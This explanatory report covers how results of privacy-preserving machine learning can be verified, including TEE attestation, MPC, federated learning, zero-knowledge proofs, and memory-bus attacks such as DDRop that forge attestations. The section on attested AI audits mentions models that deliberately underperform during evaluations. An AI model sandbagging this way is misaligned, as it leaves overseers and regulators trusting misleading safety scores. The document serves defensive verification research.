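# Verifying the results of privacy-preserving machine learning: what trusted execution, multi-party computation and federated learning can and cannot guarantee

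## What does it mean to verify a result computed on private data?

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a set of techniques for training or running a model on data that the people doing the computing may not see. Hospitals and banks are typical users. Pooling their data would give them better models, but the law or caution stops them from handing it over. Hiding the data also makes the results harder to verify, because a checker who may not see the inputs cannot use the obvious method of running the computation again on the same inputs.

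Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to train a shared model that diagnoses a disease from patient records. None has enough patients to train a good model alone, and none will show its records to the others. They agree on which records each will use, how each will remove names and addresses, which model they will train and for how many rounds. They must then convince a regulator that they followed this plan, but the regulator is not allowed to see the records either. Examples like this are common in the field. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) works through a version with four hospitals, and the design in *zkFL-Health* (2025) includes an independent regulator who checks a shared log without privileged access to the raw data.

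Such a plan can fail even if nobody sets out to sabotage it. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a data provider that accidentally misconfigures a cleaning step and another that promises to train on a set of patient data but uses only part of it to save money. Guo and colleagues point out that claims about a model's training now rest mostly on the reputation of whoever makes them, and with several data providers, anyone relying on those claims has to trust every provider. Even if the hospitals could publish everything, that would not fully settle the matter, because rerunning the training is expensive and an honest rerun may still give a different model, since training is not deterministic.

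### Three ways to compute on hidden data

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia has extended the idea to the graphics processors that train large models. The three hospitals could rent a cloud server with a TEE, send it their records over encrypted channels and let the program inside train on the pooled data without the cloud company being able to read them. Before sending anything, they would ask for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program the TEE loaded and its configuration. The attestation contains a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, which the hospitals compare with the fingerprint of the program they agreed on.

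Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the output, without special hardware. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up their cases of the disease, and A has 40. A picks three numbers that add up to 40, such as 17, −60 and 83, keeps one and sends one each to B and C. B and C split their own counts in the same way. Each hospital then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the result, and the three results add up to the total number of cases. No hospital sees another's count. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a single piece carries no information about the count. Multiplying hidden numbers takes more messages, but a protocol that can add and multiply can in principle carry out any computation, including training a model.

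In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it further on its own records and returns the change. The server averages these changes into a new model and repeats the process. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a "cross-device" setting, with up to ten billion phones or other devices, from a "cross-silo" one, typically with 2 to 100 organisations. The hospitals are a cross-silo case. Because the updates can still leak information about patients, Usynin, Ziller and colleagues (2021) object in *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* to calling federated learning alone privacy-preserving. Many systems add secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of the participants' updates but hides the individual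 ones.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs), multi-party computation (MPC) and federated learning are mainly designed to hide data. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) class all three as tools for "input privacy", the ability to process information without seeing it, and use a letter to show how that differs from verification. The envelope keeps the postal service from reading the letter, but it takes a signature to show who wrote it and an unbroken wax seal to show that nobody changed it on the way. The distinction is less clear in computing, because TEEs are also designed to stop tampering and MPC protocols are also meant to give their participants a correct answer. But these guarantees cover only part of what the regulator wants to know, and some of them apply only to the hospitals.

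### Six claims that people run together

A result has integrity when it is what the agreed program gives on the agreed inputs, with nothing altered, dropped or replaced. Allen and colleagues compress this to one line, Output = Program(Input). For a joint computation the line contains several claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (security researchers' shorthand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), list seven for federated learning, four about the participants and three about the server. Regrouped to fit TEEs and MPC as well, they come to six:

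- The inputs were the agreed ones. Hospital A promised five years of records and used all five, not the most convenient two.
- The inputs were valid, which means that each met a stated rule, such as a limit on the size of an update. A valid input need not be true: a record with a wrong diagnosis in the right format passes.
- The right program and model were in use. Nobody ran an older version of the code, or one without the step that removes names.
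- The computation was correct. Every step of the program gave the result that it should.
- Nothing was replayed or left out. Hospital B did not resend last week's update to save itself the work, and the server did not quietly drop hospital C's.
- The output arrived unaltered. The model in front of the regulator is the one that came out of the training, and all three hospitals received the same one.

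Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. Suppose hospital A proves that its update stays under the size limit. Anybody can make up a list of numbers that meets such a limit, as Rizzini and colleagues note, so A may not have trained on anything. If A instead proves that it carried out the agreed training step correctly, but never fixed in advance which records it would use, the others know that the step was correct on some data but not which data. Even if all three hospitals do everything right, the server can still combine their updates incorrectly.

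All six claims can be true of a model that is inaccurate, unfair or unsafe. If hospital A's staff recorded diagnoses carelessly for five years, even a perfectly verified training run will reproduce their mistakes. Rizzini and colleagues observe that a participant can also poison a model deliberately by choosing harmful training examples, committing to them openly and training on them exactly as agreed. Usynin and colleagues treat data quality as a separate problem from the correctness of the computation, and a much harder one.

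Testing the finished model is the right way to measure its accuracy, but it cannot replace checks on the training. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answers, in such a way that no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one. The regulator therefore needs both test results and evidence about how the model was trained.

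### Who is able to check

The value of a check depends greatly on who can perform it, which may be only the participants, a particular outsider, or everybody. Korneev and Ramon's survey of verifiable federated learning among organisations defines it as learning in which "selected parties" can verify that all participants did their tasks correctly.

A check can work and still convince very few people. One example is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from a message with a secret key and the receiver checks with the same key. If the hospitals give the regulator the key, the regulator can confirm that nobody changed the model on the way. A patients' association without the key cannot confirm this, and the regulator cannot prove it to a court by showing the tag, because anyone who holds the key could have made the tag. The regulator is a designated verifier, meaning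 a particular party who holds the secret or the data needed for a check, so that others must take its word.

Public verifiability means that anyone, including people who took no part in the computation, can check the result from published evidence. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023) traces the idea to electronic voting and defines it formally. Encoding a private input x produces a hidden version of x and a tag τx. Whoever computes the function f returns a hidden output σy and a tag τy, and a procedure Verify(σy, τx, τy) returns 1 to accept the output or 0 to reject it. The scheme is secure if any efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of getting a 1 for an output that decodes to anything other than f(x). It is publicly verifiable if it stays secure and x stays private even when τx is public.

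Some schemes for checking a federated server rely on secret parameters that a trusted authority gives the participants at the start. Rizzini and colleagues left these schemes out of their comparison because a regulator who never received the parameters cannot verify anything, even afterwards with the complete record. They also class evidence from TEEs as designated verification, because its value depends on trusting the chip maker's keys and services. This stretches the term somewhat, since many people may be able to check the signature on an attestation, though they all have to trust the same company.

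### Dishonest parties, and tools for catching them

A guarantee also depends on how badly the participants are assumed to behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets. For example, hospital B trains as agreed, but keeps and studies every message it receives for clues about A's patients. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol, for instance by sending an invented update. Korneev and Ramon (2024), in *SoK*, add an intermediate type, the "forger", who may falsify data but otherwise follows the protocol. They also assume that well-known organisations will cheat only where others cannot detect it, because they risk their reputations and legal liability. If that is right, verification among hospitals matters largely as a deterrent, so it must have a real chance of detecting cheating.

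The simplest tool is a commitment, a short value that hides data but prevents its owner from changing the data before revealing it, or "opening" the commitment. Cryptographers call these two properties "hiding" and "binding". Each hospital could publish a commitment to its records before training starts, so that any later dispute would concern those records. Some commitments also allow arithmetic, in the sense that C(a + b) = C(a) · C(b). If the three hospitals publish such commitments to their updates, anyone can multiply them to get a commitment to the sum, which nobody can open to a false total. A commitment to false records is still binding, so it does not show that the records are accurate.

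A zero-knowledge proof is a proof that a statement about hidden data is true which reveals nothing else about the data. The usual illustration has two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who suspects that they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped. Korneev and Ramon list the three properties that a proof must have, and the game has them all:

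- Completeness: an honest prover convinces an honest verifier of a true statement. If the colours differ, the prover answers correctly every time.
- Soundness: a cheat almost never convinces the verifier of a false one. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and will soon guess wrong.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The friend ends up sure that the colours differ, with no idea which ball is red.

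The game convinces only the friend. A stranger who watches a recording of it cannot rule out that the two players agreed on the swaps beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic solves this by replacing the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function, which the prover cannot control. Bontekoe and colleagues note that this step makes such proofs publicly verifiable, meaning that anyone can check the resulting file. In the hospital case, the proof might show that A's update is what the agreed training step produces from the records in A's published commitment. This single proof would cover both the agreed inputs and the correct computation, though producing one for a large model still takes a great deal of computation.

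Soundness error, the highest probability with which a false result passes a check, puts a number on "almost never". One round of the ball game has a soundness error of one half, and twenty rounds bring it below one in a million. Cruder checks have a soundness error too. For example, an auditor with access to hospital A's data might rerun 10 of its 100 training rounds, chosen at random. The auditor would miss the fraud less than once in a thousand times if A faked half of the rounds, but nine times in ten if A faked only one. The soundness error is the worst case, 0.9, and whether the regulator can accept it depends on how much damage one faked round can do.

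### What the basic technologies cover

In *Verifiability for privacy-preserving computing on distributed data*, a 2025 journal survey of 37 schemes, Bontekoe and colleagues found that methods for private computation almost always come with clear privacy guarantees, but often do not by themselves guarantee that the data is authentic or let anyone verify the computation. They add that even a correct computation can give a wrong or malicious output if a participant supplies false inputs. Only one of the surveyed schemes aimed to provide both verifiability and authenticated inputs.

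This is a judgement about a large literature, but work on each of the three technologies supports it. Guo and colleagues report that the measurement in a TEE's attestation typically leaves out the datasets, since these may not be available when the program loads. Allen and colleagues write that MPC produces no proof of integrity that an outsider can check later, and that federated learning does not ensure the integrity of the contributed data or the computation. According to *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), secure aggregation keeps federated learning updates confidential but does not stop a malicious server from tampering with their total.

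Researchers have built extensions to address many of these gaps. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds zero-knowledge proofs of training to federated learning. The table shows the three technologies without such extensions. The entries for TEEs assume that the hardware's protection holds. Those for MPC assume a protocol that withstands malicious parties, and the guarantees apply only to the participants, not to the regulator. Those for federated learning assume that the server receives the updates in the clear and averages them.

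| Claim | TEE | MPC | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs were the agreed ones | Usually not: the measurement covers the program, seldom the data | No: each party enters what it likes | No |
| The inputs were valid | Only if the loaded program checks them | Only if the agreed function checks them | The server can check the updates, not the records behind them |
| The right program and model were in use | Yes for the program at loading; for the model only if the measurement covers it | Yes for the function; a model that one party supplies in private is an input like any other | No: each hospital trains out of sight |
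| The computation was correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nothing was replayed or left out | In part: the checker can demand a fresh attestation, but the machine's owner can withhold inputs | Yes, within one run | No: the server can drop or reuse updates |
| The output arrived unaltered | Yes, if the program signs it with a key tied to the attestation | Yes, if it arrives: in many protocols a cheat can stop it | No: the server can change the model or send out different ones |

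## What does a trusted execution environment's attestation prove?

The favourable entries for TEEs in the table above depend on attestation. Without it, a cloud company could run the hospitals' program on an ordinary server, or run a different program, and nobody outside the company would notice. This section uses AMD's SEV-SNP as an example because *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes its attestation field by field. SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run many such machines on one server.

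### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose hospital A wants to send its records to a virtual machine in the cloud. While that machine loads, a small security processor on the AMD chip measures it. The hypervisor cannot read or change what happens inside this processor. It goes through the machine's initial memory in blocks called pages, and for page i it computes

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

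where H is a hash function. Each value includes the one before it, so a single changed byte, or the same pages in a different order, leads to a different final value. That final value is the measurement. It typically covers the firmware, the Linux kernel and its settings, a small start-up file system and the processor's starting state. It leaves out whatever the machine loads later from a disk or a network.

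Once the machine is running, the program inside can request a report of about one kilobyte from the security processor. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is switched off, and 64 bytes chosen by the program. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from the firmware version and secrets burned into the chip. AMD certifies this key, and the certificates lead back to a root key that AMD keeps offline. A chip with outdated firmware signs with a different key, so hospital A can refuse its reports.

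A signed report could be old, or it could come from a different machine than the one hospital A is connected to. To rule out both, hospital A sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number. The program creates a new key for the encrypted session and puts a hash of that key and the challenge into the report's 64 free bytes. If the hash is correct, the report is recent and the other end of the session is inside the measured machine. Google Cloud offers software that sets up such an "attested TLS session" (TLS is the encryption that secure websites use) between a user and a model running in a TEE.

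Hospital A now downloads the chip's certificate from AMD and checks that it leads to a copy of AMD's root key that A already had, and that AMD has not revoked it. A then verifies the signature and compares the measurement, settings, firmware version and free bytes with what it expected. Asad and colleagues stress that the signature alone proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. A dishonest operator can run the wrong program and still get a valid signature.

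These checks can be automatic. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a key broker that runs in a TEE and releases a decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running a specific version of specific code. Hospital A could upload encrypted records and use such a broker to control the release of the key. A model's owner can protect its weights (its learned numbers) in the same way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the protected memory.

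### What the CPU and the GPU each cover

Early TEEs, of which Intel's SGX is the best known, protected part of a single application. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) puts the protected memory of SGX's first version at about 128 megabytes for all programs together, far too little for a language model. SGX's advantage was a small trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

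Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine instead. They encrypt its memory, keep the hypervisor from reading it or changing it unnoticed, and sign a report about what they loaded. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that developers no longer have to write special software for such machines. But the trusted computing base now includes an entire operating system. According to Asad and colleagues, the two products differ mostly in naming and firmware details. One difference that matters to a verifier is that TDX has extra registers in which software can record what it loads after start-up. On AMD systems, the measured kernel can check the disk's contents against a known hash, or a simulated security chip can keep the record.

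Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, introduced with its H100 chip, blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and encrypts data sent between the GPU and the CPU. The GPU also signs a report with a key that NVIDIA certifies. This report identifies the chip, its firmware and its configuration, but not the model or the training program, so the hospitals need the CPU's report for those.

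Genuine reports from the CPU and the GPU are not enough on their own, because they might come from different computers. The program in the measured virtual machine therefore has to challenge the GPU, check its report, open an encrypted link to that same GPU and refuse to continue if anything is wrong. Hospital A can rely on this check because the measurement covers the code that performs it. Alternatively, the program can put a hash of the GPU's report in the 64 free bytes of its own report, so that A can check the GPU's evidence directly. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) found no ready-made code for protecting the whole path from a laptop through an AMD processor to an H100, and presents a prototype that does so. Anyone who relies on the combined evidence has to trust both NVIDIA and the maker of the CPU.

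Some customers rely on a service to check attestation evidence. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product whose evidence goes to Intel Trust Authority, which Cohere calls an independent attestation service. The service is independent of Cohere, but Intel makes some of the processors whose evidence such a service has to check.

### Linking a measurement to source code

A measurement from an AMD chip is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits, and the regulator cannot tell from the digits alone whether the program removes patients' names. The measurement helps only if somebody can say which program it belongs to and what that program does. Tinfoil (2025), a company that sells private access to AI models, argues that without a way to verify the code, a rogue employee, or a provider under a court order, could switch off a service's privacy protections and users would never find out.

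Publishing the source code may not be enough for the regulator to check the measurement, because the machine runs a compiled file, and two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files. A different timestamp in the file or a newer version of a library is enough to change the measurement. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. If the build is reproducible, the regulator can compile the hospitals' program itself, calculate the expected measurement with a free tool and compare it with the report. Otherwise, the regulator has to trust whoever compiled the file. If the source is secret, Asad and colleagues note, attestation proves that a specific program is running but not that it behaves as advertised.

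The measurement must also cover the program whose results are being verified. Confidential AI had this problem on its own servers, where the measurement covered the system that starts programs but not the programs themselves, so different programs on the same server had the same attestation. One fix is for the measured system to identify each program and put that identity in the report's free bytes.

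Public logs address another risk, that an operator might run the published program for most people and a special version for one target. If every release has to appear in a log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from, and users' software rejects any measurement that is not in the log, then the special version has to appear there too. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, adds that logs of code and attestations let auditors establish later what ran on a given day. According to *Is private inference real yet?* (2026), one client program for the provider NEAR AI also refuses to connect after the logged code changes until its maintainers have approved the new version.

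None of this helps unless someone reads the code carefully. In May 2026, the same review found that another provider, Phala, ran its models from development images that let the operator log in remotely. The measured start-up script included the login, so the attestation was accurate even though the operator could still get in. Miller reports that the software underlying several such services has had one professional audit, in 2025, and that volunteers do most of the remaining work. Four volunteer reviews, one of them his own, missed the same flaw in one service.

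### What the regulator may conclude

Suppose the hospitals train their model on a rented server with SEV-SNP. Guo and colleagues found that measurements usually leave out the datasets, so the hospitals write the program to check each hospital's records against the commitment that hospital published beforehand. The program then trains the model and writes a short document listing the three commitments, the regulator's challenge and a fingerprint of the finished model. Finally, it requests a report with a hash of this document in the 64 free bytes. The regulator has the document, the report, the source code and the public log, but no patient records.

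| What the regulator checks | What it may conclude |
|---|---|
| The signature leads to AMD's root key, and AMD has not revoked the certificate | A genuine AMD processor with the stated firmware signed the report |
| Compiling the published source gives the same measurement, and debugging is off | The processor had loaded this program |
| The hash of the document matches the free bytes, and the challenge is right | The measured machine vouched for this model and these three commitments, after the regulator sent its challenge |
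| The source code writes the document only after training on records that match the commitments | The model is the result of the agreed training on those records |
| The log shows this version of the program before the training began | Nobody chose the program after seeing the result |

This evidence supports four of the six claims from the previous section: the run used the agreed inputs, it used the right program, the computation was correct, and the output was not altered. It also supports input validity if the program checks for it.

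The conclusion in the fourth row needs the most care. The processor signs 64 bytes that came from inside the machine but does not monitor the training, so the regulator infers from the source code what those bytes mean. If a bug in the program lets an attacker take it over after loading, the attacker can request an equally valid report for any model. Asad and colleagues make the general point that attesting a machine's initial state does not show what happens to it later. The regulator is therefore relying on somebody's reading of the source code, and on the kernel and libraries that came with it.

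False records pass every check in the table. The hospitals could also train five models and submit only the report for the one they liked best, and the evidence would not reveal the other runs unless the program had to register each run in the log before the run started. The cloud company can stop a run at any time, since SEV-SNP does not guarantee that a machine will keep running.

The regulator also has to trust AMD. According to Asad and colleagues, this means trusting that the silicon has no backdoors, the root keys are stored safely, and the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws. The design does not defend against invasive physical attacks, so the hospitals and the regulator must also trust whoever houses the server not to tamper with it. In a commercial cloud, this is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, so the hospitals have to trust it with the hardware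 even though they don't trust its software. If hospital A housed the server, hospitals B and C and the regulator would have to trust A.

### Is this public verifiability?

Anyone can carry out the checks in the table, because they require no secret key. A patients' association could repeat them as easily as the regulator. By contrast, only people who hold the key can verify the message authentication code in the previous section.

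But Bontekoe and colleagues' definition of public verifiability also requires that no efficient attacker can get a false result accepted, except with negligible probability. AMD could get one accepted by certifying a signing key that belongs to no chip. So could anyone who extracted a key from a real chip, as researchers have done with one generation of AMD processors. Anyone can examine the evidence, but it is reliable only if the maker is honest and the machine is physically secure. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on either condition, but according to MIRI, using one to prove which model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

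*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating the computation on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe and depend less on a single maker. The paper notes that an attacker would then have to break every maker's TEE to pass off a false result, but only one to leak the hidden data, because all of them would hold it.

An attestation report is harder to check later than at the time of training. AMD's report contains no date, and a regulator who arrives a year after the training cannot have sent the challenge. The regulator needs the stored report, the certificates, the source code, the exact tools that compiled it, and a log entry that dates the report. The date matters because anyone who learns to extract keys from a generation of processors can forge reports that look years old. Only reports that entered a public log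 before the keys could be extracted then remain reliable evidence.

### Benchmarks on a hidden model

Schnabl and colleagues use attestation for safety tests of AI models. The company that owns a model doesn't want to give the model's weights to an auditor, and the auditor doesn't want to give the company the test questions, because the company could train the model to pass the test. Users want to know whether the model that answers them is the one that passed.

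In this design, a TEE generates a fresh encryption key and attests to it. After checking the attestation, the company sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the rest of the system, and releases a single overall score. It then publishes an attestation in a public log that links the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. When the company later offers the model to users from a TEE, the TEE compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score. A user who gets a harmful answer can show this attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

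The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Schnabl and colleagues compressed to fit into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model scored 51.4% in the enclave and 52.6% and 48.6% on two ordinary servers. They attribute these differences to random sampling. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU. Rates of toxic answers were similar, at 2.4% in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU.

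So the enclave itself did not distort the results, but the compression and smaller context size apparently did. This matters because the design allows a company to have a compressed model tested and then offer users the full one. An additional attestation proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The seven-point gap on MMLU is a reason for caution about treating one as a stand-in for the other.

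Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) with the prototype cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable server without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the server without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

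Everyone involved has to trust Amazon, which designs the Nitro hardware and runs the data centre. The attestation covers how the test was run, not how good the test is. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations, and such a model would get a valid attestation for its misleading score.

### The laboratories' private-inference designs

AI companies have begun to offer private inference, which means running their own models in TEEs so that they cannot read their customers' prompts. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta had such systems in production by late 2025, but users still had to trust the hardware makers, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

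The systems differ in how much an outsider can check. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software images in a public log, and its devices send requests only to servers whose measurements appear there. Researchers can therefore examine what runs, although Apple makes the hardware, writes the software and operates the service. Google's Private AI Compute is harder to assess. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, criticises it as closed-source software with no compiled program available for inspection, which would leave outsiders with nothing to compare a measurement against. Meta's Private Processing uses the same general approach for AI features in WhatsApp.

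The *Confidential Inference Paper* by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic lists processor and memory isolation and attestation of the running program among the guarantees a service provider should give. Irregular summarises the aim as assuring both the model's owner and its users that even the provider cannot access their data. *OpenPcc* describes the paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

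Anthropic's more recent measures for business customers depend on who stores the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had to accept 30 days of data retention. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), describes a system Anthropic announced in September that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. Holding the keys gives customers control over stored data but doesn't show them which program handles a prompt while the model is answering.

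OpenAI is further along with attestation itself. On 25 November 2026 it began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". It also reports that the product is in alpha and that OpenAI has given no date for a general release. A companion system, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across a customer's conversations. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) promises that OpenAI staff will receive only the category and severity of an alert, never the content. Attestation could support this promise about what a program sends out if the measurement covered the monitoring software and outsiders could read the code.

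Frequent updates make this harder because every update changes the measurement. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates among the open problems of such systems, along with trust boundaries and appeals. Customers can have someone review each new version before they accept it, but this is slow and expensive for a service that changes every week. AMD's hardware also lets them accept any version signed with a particular key, but if the provider holds that key, they still have to trust the provider.

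## How have trusted execution guarantees failed?

The regulator in the hospital example has to assume that the processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, that nobody has tampered with the server, that the connection leads to the right machine, and that the operator runs the measured software securely. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and attackers showed that each of these assumptions can fail.

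Firmware flaws are the easiest to deal with because the maker can usually fix them with an update. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a review in which Google found five vulnerabilities in the firmware behind Intel TDX and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements. Intel patched all five vulnerabilities. In August, Intel (2026) announced more high-severity flaws in the same firmware and released updates for them. Other findings threaten privacy but not integrity. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who found that a malicious cloud host can infer private data from a protected machine, which could expose the hospitals' records but would not change their model. Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following the company's guidelines.

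Refusing outdated firmware helps only if the verifier checks the version properly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in this check from the security company's audit of Meta's Private Processing. WhatsApp accepted the firmware's own report of its patch level, which compromised firmware could falsify. Meta now takes the patch level from AMD's signed certificate.

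### Tampering with a server's memory

Physical attacks are harder to fix. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers disclosed at least four that require attaching a small device to a server's memory. According to SecurityWeek, the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. DDRop also works on DDR5.

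| Attack | Products affected | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Secrecy and integrity of protected data and, on AMD SEV-SNP, integrity of the attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel's server version of SGX with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of protected data, including the keys that sign attestations |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory and, through them, Nvidia's GPU attestation | Secrecy of protected data, including the keys that sign attestations on Intel systems |
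| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX, Intel's server version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Integrity of protected memory and, on TDX, of the attestation itself |

DDRop is the most serious of these attacks for anyone verifying a result from a current server, because it can change protected data, whereas TEE.fail only reads it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) ran their own virtual machine on Intel TDX and obtained a valid attestation report for it that contained the measurement of a different, trusted program. If the hospitals had used TDX, the regulator could have compiled the published source code, found that the measurement matched and accepted a model that some other program had produced.

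The parts for the device cost $159, not counting research and assembly. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server and control of the software that runs on it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack could read another customer's protected memory only in TDX's default mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that attackers could still forge their own machine's measurement in TDX's stronger, optional mode. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the researchers could interfere with protected machines but did not demonstrate a forged attestation.

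### Old data that still decrypts

DDRop works because the memory encryption in these products does not guarantee freshness. Memory is fresh if a program that reads from an address gets the last value that it wrote there. When the processor writes a value v to an address a, it stores roughly

c = E(k, a, v)

where E is the encryption function and k is a secret key. Nothing in the formula depends on when the processor wrote the value. Suppose the hospitals' program saves the model from training round 57 in place of the one from round 56. If the new data never reaches the memory, the old data is still there, and it decrypts correctly because the key and the address are the same as before. The program continues from round 56, and the processor notices nothing wrong. Hospital A's random challenge doesn't help, because it shows that the report is recent, not that the memory is.

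The formula also gives the same value at the same address the same encrypted form every time, so the encrypted data reveals something about the original. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this deterministic encryption as a root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

Intel and AMD accepted these weaknesses to encrypt the very large memories of cloud servers. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel has discontinued that line, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai writes that a real fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor and that, as of 2026, waiting for one is not realistic. Software countermeasures exist for TEE.fail, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that they are likely to be expensive.

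### Are physical attacks the makers' problem?

The chip makers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for countermeasures to TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to an earlier statement that also put such attacks out of scope.

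De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the server. A technician could install the device, someone could tamper with the hardware during delivery, or the authorities could compel the provider to give them access.

The makers published this limit in their documentation in advance. How much it matters depends on whom the customer wants protection from. If the hospitals mainly fear a hacker who has taken over the cloud company's software, they lose little, since the hacker has no physical access to the server. If they fear the cloud company itself, they have to rely on its incentives. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, argue that a provider caught attacking its own data centre would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This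 seems plausible for a large cloud company with three hospitals among its thousands of customers.

The makers' exclusion of physical attacks is much less reasonable when the operator benefits directly from a false result. Suppose an AI company hosts its own model and wants to convince a regulator that the model passed a safety test. The company has unlimited time alone with the server and can easily afford the $159 attack. Because the makers exclude such attacks, the attestation gives the regulator little of the assurance it wanted. The alternative is a cryptographic proof, which needs no trusted hardware but takes far more computation to produce.

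The Hacker News found no evidence in 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on another such attack, Battering RAM, says an attacker can carry it out without leaving any trace.

### Proving where a machine is

Forged attestations are a problem even for people who trust their cloud company completely. Ordinary attestation identifies the program but not the location of the machine, so an attacker can buy a server, forge a report at home and pretend the server belongs to the company, without entering its data centre.

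Rezabek and colleagues propose adding evidence of the server's location to the attestation. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records how the server started up. In their design, the cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres, and the verifier checks that the TPM's evidence and the TEE's attestation came from the same physical server. They built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. The design does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which has no registers for recording what a machine loads after it starts.

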